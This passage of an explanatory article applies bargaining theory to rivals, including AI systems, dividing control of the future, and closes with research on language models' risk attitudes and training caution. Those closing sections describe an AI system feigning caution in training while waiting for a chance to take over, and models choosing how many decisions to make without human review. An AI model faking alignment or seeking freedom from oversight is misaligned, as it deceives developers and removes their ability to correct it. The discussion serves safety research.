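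A contender might try to protect itself without an agreement by buying a stake in every likely winner. Bostrom and colleagues explain that this is difficult because many promising companies don't sell shares to the public, a country can't easily buy part of a rival's economy, and technology may change too quickly for investors to adjust in time. A negotiated share could provide the same protection, but only if the agreement lasts. Bostrom and colleagues warn that rapid change could weaken existing agreements, and they recommend keeping institutions stable enough for people to benefit from deals they make while the outcome is still uncertain.

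Contenders who are unsure who will win may still fail to agree, because they can be optimistic about how their power will grow. Tomasik compares their choice to that of start-up founders deciding whether to sell now or wait for a better price. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that. Tomasik still says he would not accept too small a share on behalf of people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, because he thinks their small movement could grow a great deal. Other movements may also expect to grow, and if they all hold out for a larger share, some will wait until a rival no longer needs to bargain with them.

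## Which division is chosen and whether it is honoured

Contenders who know that a deal would benefit them both can still fight over its terms. A wider range of acceptable divisions gives them more to gain by agreeing, but also more to disagree about. At even odds, two contenders who value a share at its square root and have nothing to lose by fighting would each accept any share above 25%, so the harder bargainer could end up with almost three times as much as the other. Tomasik points out that every division in such a range is stable once both sides expect it. If one side is certain to insist on 70%, the other must accept 30% or lose the deal.

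### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick a single division. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the values of what the two sides would get if they failed to agree, which here means the values of fighting. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over these fallbacks:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions (Volij and Winter, 2002, *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*). No other feasible deal is better for both sides than the one it selects. If the two sides' situations are identical, they do equally well. Removing options they would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged. Changing the units in which either side measures value also leaves it unchanged, so nobody has to compare one side's satisfaction with the other's.

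When two linear contenders want the same resources, the rule gives Contender 1 a share of *p* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/2. If both would lose equally by fighting, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning, which is the split Tomasik attributed to Fearon. If the odds are even but fighting would lose one side 5% of the prize and the other 15%, the side that would lose less gets 55%.

Tomasik applies the rule to his ecologists and welfarists, using the frontier *E* = 100 − *W*²/100. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the fallbacks are 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. The solution maximises

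(*W* − 20)(*E* − 80) = (*W* − 20)(20 − *W*²/100)

This product is largest when 3*W*² − 40*W* − 2,000 = 0, which gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. (Tomasik checks only even values of *W* and gets roughly 34 and 88.) Compared with the contest, the welfarists gain 13 and the ecologists gain 9.

Some models of haggling also lead to Nash's split. In one, two sides take turns making offers, and both lose something by delay. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that their split approaches Nash's as they become more patient. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. Two similar players end up with half each. These results give some reason to treat Nash's rule as a prediction, but only for contenders who bargain in roughly these ways.

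The timing of the bargain also matters. Forethought suggests that if people bargained now, many could get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources (each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last) and much harder to meet.

With three or more contenders, a division can be better for each of them than the contest and still be rejected, because some of them could do better by joining forces. Suppose three equal contenders with linear values consider an even split, but any two of them would have an 80% chance of beating the third. Two allies could expect 40% each by fighting, so they would reject the even split. If the deal gave those two 40% each, the contender left with 20% could tempt one of them into a new alliance, because that pair would get 60% under the deal but could expect 80% by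 fighting. A division can satisfy every pair only if an alliance can expect at most two thirds of the prize after its losses. The premises at the start of this article compare the agreement only with a contest in which everyone fights alone, so they do not rule this problem out.

### What caution costs a bargainer

Diminishing returns make a deal easier to reach, but they also weaken the contender that has them. Suppose a linear contender faces one with square-root values, at even odds and with no losses from fighting. If the linear contender's share is *x*, the Nash solution maximises

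(*x* − 0.5)(√(1 − *x*) − 0.5)

The linear contender gets about 63% and the square-root contender gets 37%. The square-root contender gets much of what it wants from a modest share, so it gives up a lot of resources to guarantee one.

A contender with the logarithmic curve used earlier (*k* = 1,000,000) would get only 9% of the resources against a linear rival. But it would value that share 83% as much as total victory, compared with 95% for an even split.

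Contenders can therefore gain by seeming indifferent to risk. If the logarithmic contender convinced its rival that its values were linear, it could hold out for half. But if a failed bluff leads to a fight, worth 0.5, the contender should bluff only if the chance of success is at least 73%. The risk aversion that weakens its bargaining position also gives it a good reason not to bluff. If two cautious contenders both bluffed successfully, they would make matters worse, because each would seem to need half of everything and the range of divisions that seemed acceptable to both would shrink to a single point.

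Caution can weaken a bargainer, but Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that it can help when a deal is a gamble that might leave someone worse off than no deal, because the other side has to compensate a cautious party for taking that risk. For example, two people might bargain over each one's chance of winning a dollar that can't be split, with 25 cents each if they can't agree. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, note that the standard solutions give the more cautious person a better chance of winning.

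This changes if neither person knows how cautious the other is. Van Damme and Lang show that if both are sure to prefer a fair lottery to disagreement, any procedure that treats them alike and never ends in disagreement must give each a 50% chance. If one type could get better odds, everyone would claim to be that type. A procedure can give better odds to people with less to fear from disagreement only if it sometimes ends in disagreement.

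Volij and Winter consider people who value money linearly but give less weight to uncertain gains, much as Buchak's Bob does. Between two such people, more caution does not change the Nash solution. But in their model, bargainers are certain to get nothing if talks fail, whereas here failure leads to a gamble. A linear contender that squares its probabilities values an even contest at only 0.25, so the Nash solution would give it 37.5% against an ordinary linear rival. This is almost the same share as the contender with square-root values gets.

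In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies two sides that make incompatible demands and wait for each other to give in. More cautious people give in sooner. But each side has to give in often enough to keep the other willing to wait, and a more cautious opponent needs a higher chance of that to keep waiting. In one version, people do worse against more cautious opponents, and less cautious people can gain by pretending to be more cautious, the opposite of the bluff that works in the previous model. A contender therefore needs to know what kind of negotiation it is in before it decides how bold to seem.

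### Rival rules of fairness

Contenders may also disagree about which division is fair, since Nash's rule has several competitors. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from a deal. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. The relative utilitarian rule measures each side's gain as a fraction of its greatest possible gain and maximises the sum of these fractions. The plain utilitarian rule maximises total value and ignores the fallbacks. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that the relative utilitarian rule deserves a place in textbooks beside the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, so theorists have not settled the question either.

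Here is what each rule gives in Tomasik's 80/20 case.

| Rule | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 80 |
| Egalitarian | 30.6 | 90.6 |
| Relative utilitarian | 32.4 | 89.5 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 |
| Plain utilitarian | 50 | 75 |

The ecologists would rather fight than accept the plain utilitarian division. The other four rules differ by only about three points for the welfarists, who would lose at least ten by fighting over which rule to use.

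A more destructive contest makes agreement more valuable, but it can also leave more room to argue about which division is fair, because the four rules can differ more. If a contest at even odds would destroy nothing, all four give the linear contender between 62% and 64% against its square-root rival. If failing to agree would instead leave both with nothing, the linear contender gets 62% under the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, 67% under Nash's and 75% under the relative utilitarian one.

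*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) treats such disputes as a separate reason for bargaining to fail. In one of its games, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 and 2 if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. The first outcome has the highest total, the second is best for the worse-off player, and a shared coin flip between them maximises the Nash product. Two players can therefore each defend their choice on principle and still end up with nothing.

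The researchers trained simple AI agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse when they followed the same fairness rule and much worse when they followed different ones. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid, some mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner.

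Agents that could switch between several rules did much better, and failed to coordinate only when the two sides had no acceptable rule in common. But an agent willing to follow either of two rules ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner will accept only that one. In these small games, each agent knew exactly what the other wanted. Contenders for the whole future would also have to work out whether a rival was appealing to fairness sincerely or just wanted more.

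### Trusting the other side

Suppose a contender expects to receive its agreed share with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. It should accept the deal if *q* × *u*(*s*) is greater than *p* − *c*. With linear values, it needs a share of more than

(*p* − *c*)/*q*

At even odds and with no losses from fighting, a linear contender who thinks the deal has a 90% chance of being honoured would need 56% of the resources to accept it. Two such contenders would together need more than 100%. In general, their minimum shares add up to (1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂)/*q*, where *q* is the chance they give the deal of being honoured and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their losses from fighting. They can therefore agree only if their combined losses exceed 1 − *q*, which is 10% of the prize in this case.

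Other contenders can settle with less trust. At even odds and with no losses from fighting, two contenders with square-root values would accept an even split if *q* is above 71%. The threshold is 62.5% for the simulators and paperclip makers who divide stars and planets, and 53% for two contenders with the logarithmic curve. If a contender's values have a low ceiling, *q* needs to be only slightly higher than *p*, which is why Forethought's AI system would give up an even chance at the universe for a 51% chance of $394.

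All these figures are for the case where a broken deal leaves the contender with nothing. If a breach merely restarted the contest at the original odds, the deal would be worth *qs* + (1 − *q*)(*p* − *c*) to a linear contender. The contender would then accept any share above *p* − *c*, however little it trusted its rival. Distrust matters because a contender that keeps an agreement, for example by disarming or stopping its research, can be left weaker if its rival cheats. Contenders could avoid this by staying ready to fight, but they would have to keep paying for deterrence.

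Large promises are also harder to believe than small ones. Forethought thinks people might fail to convince an AI system that they would hand over half the universe, but could build a long record of paying small sums. Linear contenders are therefore in the worst position, because they need the largest shares and have the most reason to doubt they will get them.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts. Tomasik is less sure that anyone could check on a deal across great distances. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. A message from its edge would take about 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the reply would take just as long. Those who broke the agreement could also destroy any inspectors who reached their galaxy.

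Tomasik proposes placing every faction in every galaxy, so that each can keep the others in check locally. But this would lose some of the gains from letting each side have the places it values most. He thinks the future would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. Even then, the deal would last only if the AI systems carrying it out kept the same goals for billions of years, which he expects to be very difficult.

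### When power is shifting

A deal can fail even when both sides know the odds and agree on what is fair, because one of them will soon be strong enough to demand new terms. Powell shows how this can cause a war that both would prefer to avoid.

Suppose two patient contenders, A and B, value resources linearly and divide the same total every year. A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but B is catching up, and in a year the odds will be even. A war would permanently destroy 10% of the resources.

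If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the original resources every year. If it waits, B can then expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% by fighting and will accept nothing less, so A can keep at most 55%. B could offer A everything for the first year, but a patient A would still prefer an expected 63% every year, so it attacks.

Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 65% for A and 35% for B, since B can expect only 27% from a war today. But B has no way to bind itself to accept 35% once it could get 45% by fighting. In general, if waiting would lower the stronger side's chance of winning by Δ and a war would destroy a fraction *d*, a patient stronger side is sure to fight when

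Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the example, 0.18 is greater than 0.1. A war would have to destroy at least a sixth of the resources to deter A.

A slower shift gives B more time to compensate A. If A values each year's resources 5% less than the previous year's, B could keep the peace by letting A have everything for four years before the odds change. If A discounts by only 0.1% a year, it would need to have everything for nearly 200 years, and if it does not discount at all, no finite period would be enough. Contenders who care most about the distant future are therefore the hardest to compensate this way. In a race for advanced AI, A could be a leader whose rivals are catching up, or a state that fears a rival is about to move out of reach.

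Powell thinks commitment problems like this can explain long wars better than private information can. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

Concessions can shift power too, as when a state gives up a mountain pass that protects it. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result that two states never fight if each small concession makes the receiver only slightly stronger. Instead, one state concedes step by step. But a single concession that makes the receiver much stronger can lead to war. If war would destroy 10% of the resources, a concession that raised the receiver's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points could be enough to cause one. Rivals who divide computing power or weapons may therefore be safer doing so in small steps.

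### Threats

Nash's rule depends on what happens if talks fail, so a contender can improve its share by making failure worse for its rival. Nash extended his theory to cover threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015) gave this approach a firmer foundation and applied it to rivals who deal with each other repeatedly.

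In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Suppose both value resources linearly, have even odds of winning a contest for control, and would each lose 0.1 by fighting. The contest is then worth 0.4 to each, and the Nash bargaining solution is an even split.

Now Alice commits to spending a tenth of all resources on mistreating animals if the talks fail and she wins. She gains nothing from this spending, so the contest is worth 0.05 less to her. Bob considers each unit spent this way eight times as bad as a unit of his own is good, so the contest is worth 0.4 less to him. The fallbacks are now 0.35 for Alice and 0 for Bob, and the Nash solution gives Alice 67.5% of the resources and Bob 32.5%.

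Alice has gained 17.5% of everything by threatening to do something she does not want to do. Bob still does better by accepting than by refusing, so the deal satisfies ex ante dominance. But he would have done better in an ordinary contest, which was worth 0.4 to him before the threat. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises the same problem, that bargaining from a threat can leave a party worse off than if nobody had made any deal. If either side has made the contest worse on purpose, comparing the agreement with the contest does not show that settling is better.

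Nash's formula depends only on what each side would get with and without a deal, so it does not distinguish Alice's threat from the staple maximiser's offer to fit paperclips inside its staples.

If Alice won and carried out her threat, the harm would cancel out 80% of the value Bob could have got from total victory. Forethought warns that, on views that give bad things more weight than good things, executed threats could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small part of its resources. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they have to people who do.

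The contenders could agree to ignore threats when they work out each side's fallback. Forethought is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last. Alice, for example, would want something in return for giving up a profitable tactic. Forethought also says it has not studied threats closely, and that people publish little about them because spreading the ideas could make threats more common.

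### People with nothing to bargain with

A group that can neither win the contest nor harm the contenders has no claim to a share under this argument and gets only what the contenders choose to give it.

Tomasik gives the example of Farmer Joe, who believes in slavery and does not want to be persuaded otherwise. Tomasik says a compromise between Joe and opponents of slavery would be more than 99% against slavery, because its opponents have far more power. This method gives the answer Tomasik wants only because his side has already won. Where slaveholders held nearly all the power, it would have produced a compromise almost entirely in favour of slavery.

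Some groups will never be able to bargain for themselves. Forethought points out that oppressed people have often won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens cannot do. Developers might design digital minds that never complain, and people who do not yet exist cannot object. These groups' interests can still count if a contender with some power cares about them, as the welfarists care about wild animals. The animals' protection then depends on the welfarists' odds of winning, and on whether the welfarists want something else enough to give up that protection in a trade.

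## What the likely contenders want

How much contenders can gain by dividing the future depends on how many would be satisfied with a small share and how many have linear values or would rather gamble.

### Caution and the wish to be first

Most people are cautious with money. Mikaelson and colleagues cite experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people became more cautious as the stakes rose, especially when the money was real. People are also often more cautious when they decide for someone else. Both tendencies should favour settling, since a leader who fights for the whole future is gambling with other people's lives for very high stakes. But the same person may take risks with money and not with health, so caution about money is weak evidence of caution about power.

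Wanting to come first makes a contender more willing to gamble. Forethought suggests that some very rich people might want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals. Suppose a contender gets 30% of the value of total victory from having more than its rival, and the rest rises with the square root of its share. An even split is then worth 0.7 × 0.71, or just under 0.5, so the contender would prefer a 50% chance of everything. With the logarithmic curve used earlier (*k* = 1,000,000), the contender would refuse an even split only if being ahead supplied at least about 47% of the value. The students in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment may have wanted to come first when they turned down generous payments.

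### Contests that reward risk-takers

People who compete for control of the world are unlikely to be typical. Economists have long suspected that winner-take-all contests, such as races for a patent, weed out cautious competitors. Dekel and Scotchmer tested this idea with a mathematical model of evolution and found that it holds only under some conditions (*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, 1999).

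In their main model, each player inherits a fixed choice of gamble from its parent. In every generation, players from a very large population meet in random groups. The player with the highest result in each group has as many offspring as the group has members, and the others have none.

Suppose cautious players take a sure 1, while others take a long shot that pays 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both options average 1. In pairs, the cautious player wins two thirds of the time, so caution spreads. In larger groups, someone is more likely to get 2.5, and once groups have five or more members, the long-shot players take over. But a gamble that pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise beats the sure 1 even in pairs. Small groups therefore favour some gambles over a sure payoff, but not others.

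In large enough groups, only the best possible results matter. For example, in groups of 1,000, players who take a 1% chance of getting 3 and a 99% chance of getting nothing would replace those who take a guaranteed 1, even though the gamble averages only 0.03.

Risk-taking has an advantage in fewer cases when the entire population competes in a single contest and the winner's offspring replace everyone. Suppose one type has an even chance of scoring 1 or 2, and the other has an even chance of scoring 0 or 2. In a large population, the winner will almost certainly score 2, so both types win about equally often. Dekel and Scotchmer show that, when mutations are rare enough, a type comes to dominate a large population if its gamble can produce a higher score than the other type's gamble ever can.

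Dekel and Scotchmer also ask whether winner-take-all contests could explain why men take more risks than women on average. Competition among male elephant seals is close to what their model describes, since only 8.8% of the males in one study ever bred. But they call the evidence that men inherited a taste for risk from similar contests indirect at best.

A single contest for the future can't make a taste for risk evolve, but earlier contests may have selected for it among the contenders. Many people start companies, and those whose long shots succeed end up running the largest ones, much like the winners in the model's large groups. If so, the leaders of AI companies may be unusually willing to take risks. The final contest itself would involve only a few companies or states, and small groups don't generally favour risk-taking.

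Taking risks in a contest also doesn't show that someone would refuse to settle. The players in the model could not split the prize. A founder who takes long shots because second place wins nothing might accept a guaranteed half. Dekel and Scotchmer also cite a model by Karl Wärneryd in which competitors use up much of the prize by fighting over it. Many attitudes to risk can survive in that model, and when only one does, it is the one closest to indifference to risk. Contests like that would tend to produce contenders who see little difference between a sure half and an even chance at the whole prize, rather than ones who insist on gambling.

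### What great wealth leaves to want

Even contenders with ordinary wants may become more linear as they grow richer. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that people spend first on wants that are quickly satisfied, such as their own comfort, and then spend more on things they value almost as much the thousandth time as the first. People who control the resources of many galaxies would spend nearly everything on the second kind of want, even if it is weak today.

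Suppose a woman spends up to $1 million on herself and values that money logarithmically. She gives anything above that to a cause, and values each dollar she gives as much as the last dollar she spent on herself. She is offered a gamble with an even chance of winning, and will have $10,000 if she loses. The table shows the smallest sure amount she would accept instead of gambling.

| Her wealth if she wins | Smallest sure amount | As a share |
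|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | $3.2 million | 32% |
| $1 billion | $498 million | 49.8% |

Her values are the same in every row. The gamble puts her comfort at risk when the prize is small. When the prize is large, nearly all of its value to her lies in the cause, so she treats the gamble almost as a linear contender would.

The wants that remain don't have to be altruistic. Forethought gives the examples of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who collects galaxies for their own sake. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people spend a much larger fraction on altruism. Their low giving is poor evidence against linear wants in general, because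 a billionaire may keep building a fortune for reasons other than altruism.

Patient people could also come to own more of the world. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, but one saves more, so its wealth grows by 5% a year while the other's grows by 3%. After 200 years, the first group is about 47 times as rich as the second. Forethought points out that this process may be too slow to matter if people make the main decisions about the future soon.

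Reflection could push in the same direction. Forethought thinks that people who reason about ethics with the help of superintelligent advisers might be much more likely to adopt linear views that don't discount the future. But it doubts that most people would act on those conclusions. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead. People may also choose advisers who share their views, as politicians do now.

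Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in 1,000 people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, about 1 in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be altruists. If all the altruists have roughly linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people do.

Two contenders drawn at random from such a population would both have linear values only 1% of the time. In every other pair, at least one would have something to gain from certainty. But people who seek control of everything are not a random sample, and if half of them had linear values, both contenders would have them in a quarter of pairs.

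### Leaders and the people they answer to

States and companies answer to many people, most of whom have ordinary wants. Suppose a government gives every citizen equal weight, and a small share of the future would satisfy nine tenths of them, while the rest value the future in proportion to their share. If full control is worth 1 to the government, an even split is worth about 0.95 and a 50% chance of full control is worth 0.5. Half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would be more than one for every person alive. Investors who own shares in several AI companies gain little if one defeats the others, and they could lose a lot if the race does damage.

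This helps only while leaders still answer to those people. A head of government might no longer need anyone's consent once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials. Whether to settle would then depend on the leader's own values.

### How language models choose between gambles

An AI system could be a contender or make decisions for one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different average returns and levels of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve were risk-averse, but some were nearly four times as averse as others. By the paper's estimates, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B would choose a portfolio with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, while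 Mistral's Ministral 3 8B would choose the safer one.

These were quick answers, mostly from older models such as GPT-4o. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models value small gambles over tokens at their average payoff. They also tested how caution changes with the stakes. They offered models gambles with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, ranging from $10 to $10 million, and measured how much of that average each model would give up for certainty.

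| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

For comparison, someone with square-root values and no other wealth would give up about 7% of the average payout to avoid a gamble like this, and someone with logarithmic values would give up about 13%. If models were this cautious about galaxies, they would have a lot to gain from settling. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to the average at every level. The money was imaginary, and even $10 million is tiny compared with the whole future.

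These choices also don't show why a model is cautious. It might have little use for more money, like Buchak's Alice, or dislike the gamble itself, like her Bob. When a model goes by the average, it may just be treating the question as arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues compared the explanations that older and newer models gave for their choices. Among choices that followed the average, 35% of GPT-4o's explanations ignored the story around the numbers, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. Older models usually worked out the average too, but more often chose against it because of the story.

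In one story, about power, the researchers asked models to imagine choosing how many of their decisions they could make without human review. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 decisions in 100 for an even chance of 80 or 10, because the gamble averaged 45. Claude Opus 5 turned down the same gamble even when the sure option was only 14. It explained that it didn't value autonomy for its own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. If that was the real reason, the choice reflects little wish for power rather than extreme caution about risk. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not be a model's actual reasons.

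How the options were presented strongly affected some models' answers. Opus 5's valuation of a gamble with an average payout of 10 tokens changed by nearly 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question about autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. However, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models take a consistent approach to risk, based on a comparison of six models with 100 people on three tasks, including flying a drone through uncertain winds.

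### Training caution that lasts

If AI systems don't become cautious on their own, developers could try to train them to be. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two attitudes to risk, one almost indifferent and one clearly averse, and its choices closely matched both. Forethought proposes going further by offering systems gambles over real money or computing time and letting them spend what they win, subject to safety checks.

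Forethought is cautiously optimistic that such training would work. Trainers can calculate which gamble a system should choose, whereas it is hard to check whether a system has followed instructions across millions of lines of code. With the curve that Forethought recommends, the right choice doesn't depend on how much the system already owns. The training also doesn't have to give the system good goals, because even a system that wants paperclips would be safe to bargain with if it were cautious enough about resources. And caution may be quick to learn, since researchers needed only 32 examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse.

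But a system might only pretend to be cautious. If it already had ambitious long-term goals and understood that it was in training, it could give the expected answers and wait for a real chance to take over. Forethought hopes that developers can teach caution before a system is capable of this, but accepts that such systems may emerge anyway. Developers could train a system on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but even those stakes would be far smaller than control of the world.

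Forethought also conjectures that this training would change what a system ultimately wants. Suppose a system values paperclips linearly and can turn each unit of resources into one paperclip. If training makes it cautious about resources, the system must have changed its goal, become mistaken about what resources can do, or stopped acting sensibly on its goal. Mistakes and irrationality would hurt the system's performance on other tasks, so Forethought expects the goal to change.

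The system could instead learn a narrow habit. Dhoot and colleagues found signs of this in models they had trained on examples of cautious choices from a menu. When they removed the menu and asked the models to divide a budget freely, the models often answered in the format of their training examples and put everything on the gamble.

Training a model on a description of a cautious character sometimes worked better than training it on examples. In reworded tests, the best Qwen models trained on descriptions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on examples. With the Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. Descriptions such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules about what to do in particular situations.

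As a side effect, the character training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. That could make deals harder if people had to delay payment, for example until they could check a system's work. In Forethought's example, a system that would accept about $394 now would require about $633 in five years if it discounted the future by 10% a year, or about $3,000 if it discounted it by 50% a year. But an impatient system might also care less about controlling the distant future.

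Even a system that is really cautious might abandon its caution on reflection. As with Rhoda's coin flips, repetition could give it a reason to gamble, and thousands of copies of the system could face similar choices and agree to gamble together. A system that values money by its square root and has no other wealth would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but it would take 100 such flips over a sure $4,000.

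Forethought's recommended curve avoids this reversal. A system with that curve values one flip at about $38 and 100 independent flips at about $3,800, so it turns down both. Its preferences also satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that each look good to it but leave it worse off overall. Forethought therefore sees no obvious reason for a system to abandon such preferences, although it considers them unwise.

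A system that examines its own cautious preferences may still find them strange. By turning down the 100 flips, it gives up a 97% chance of ending with more than $4,000. Its preferences are consistent, but so are linear ones, so consistency alone gives it no reason to stay cautious. Later training could also wear the caution away, for example by rewarding the system for the best average results in business or research. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know what kind of training led most newer models to go by averages, so it is hard for developers to avoid the same effect in a system they want to keep cautious.
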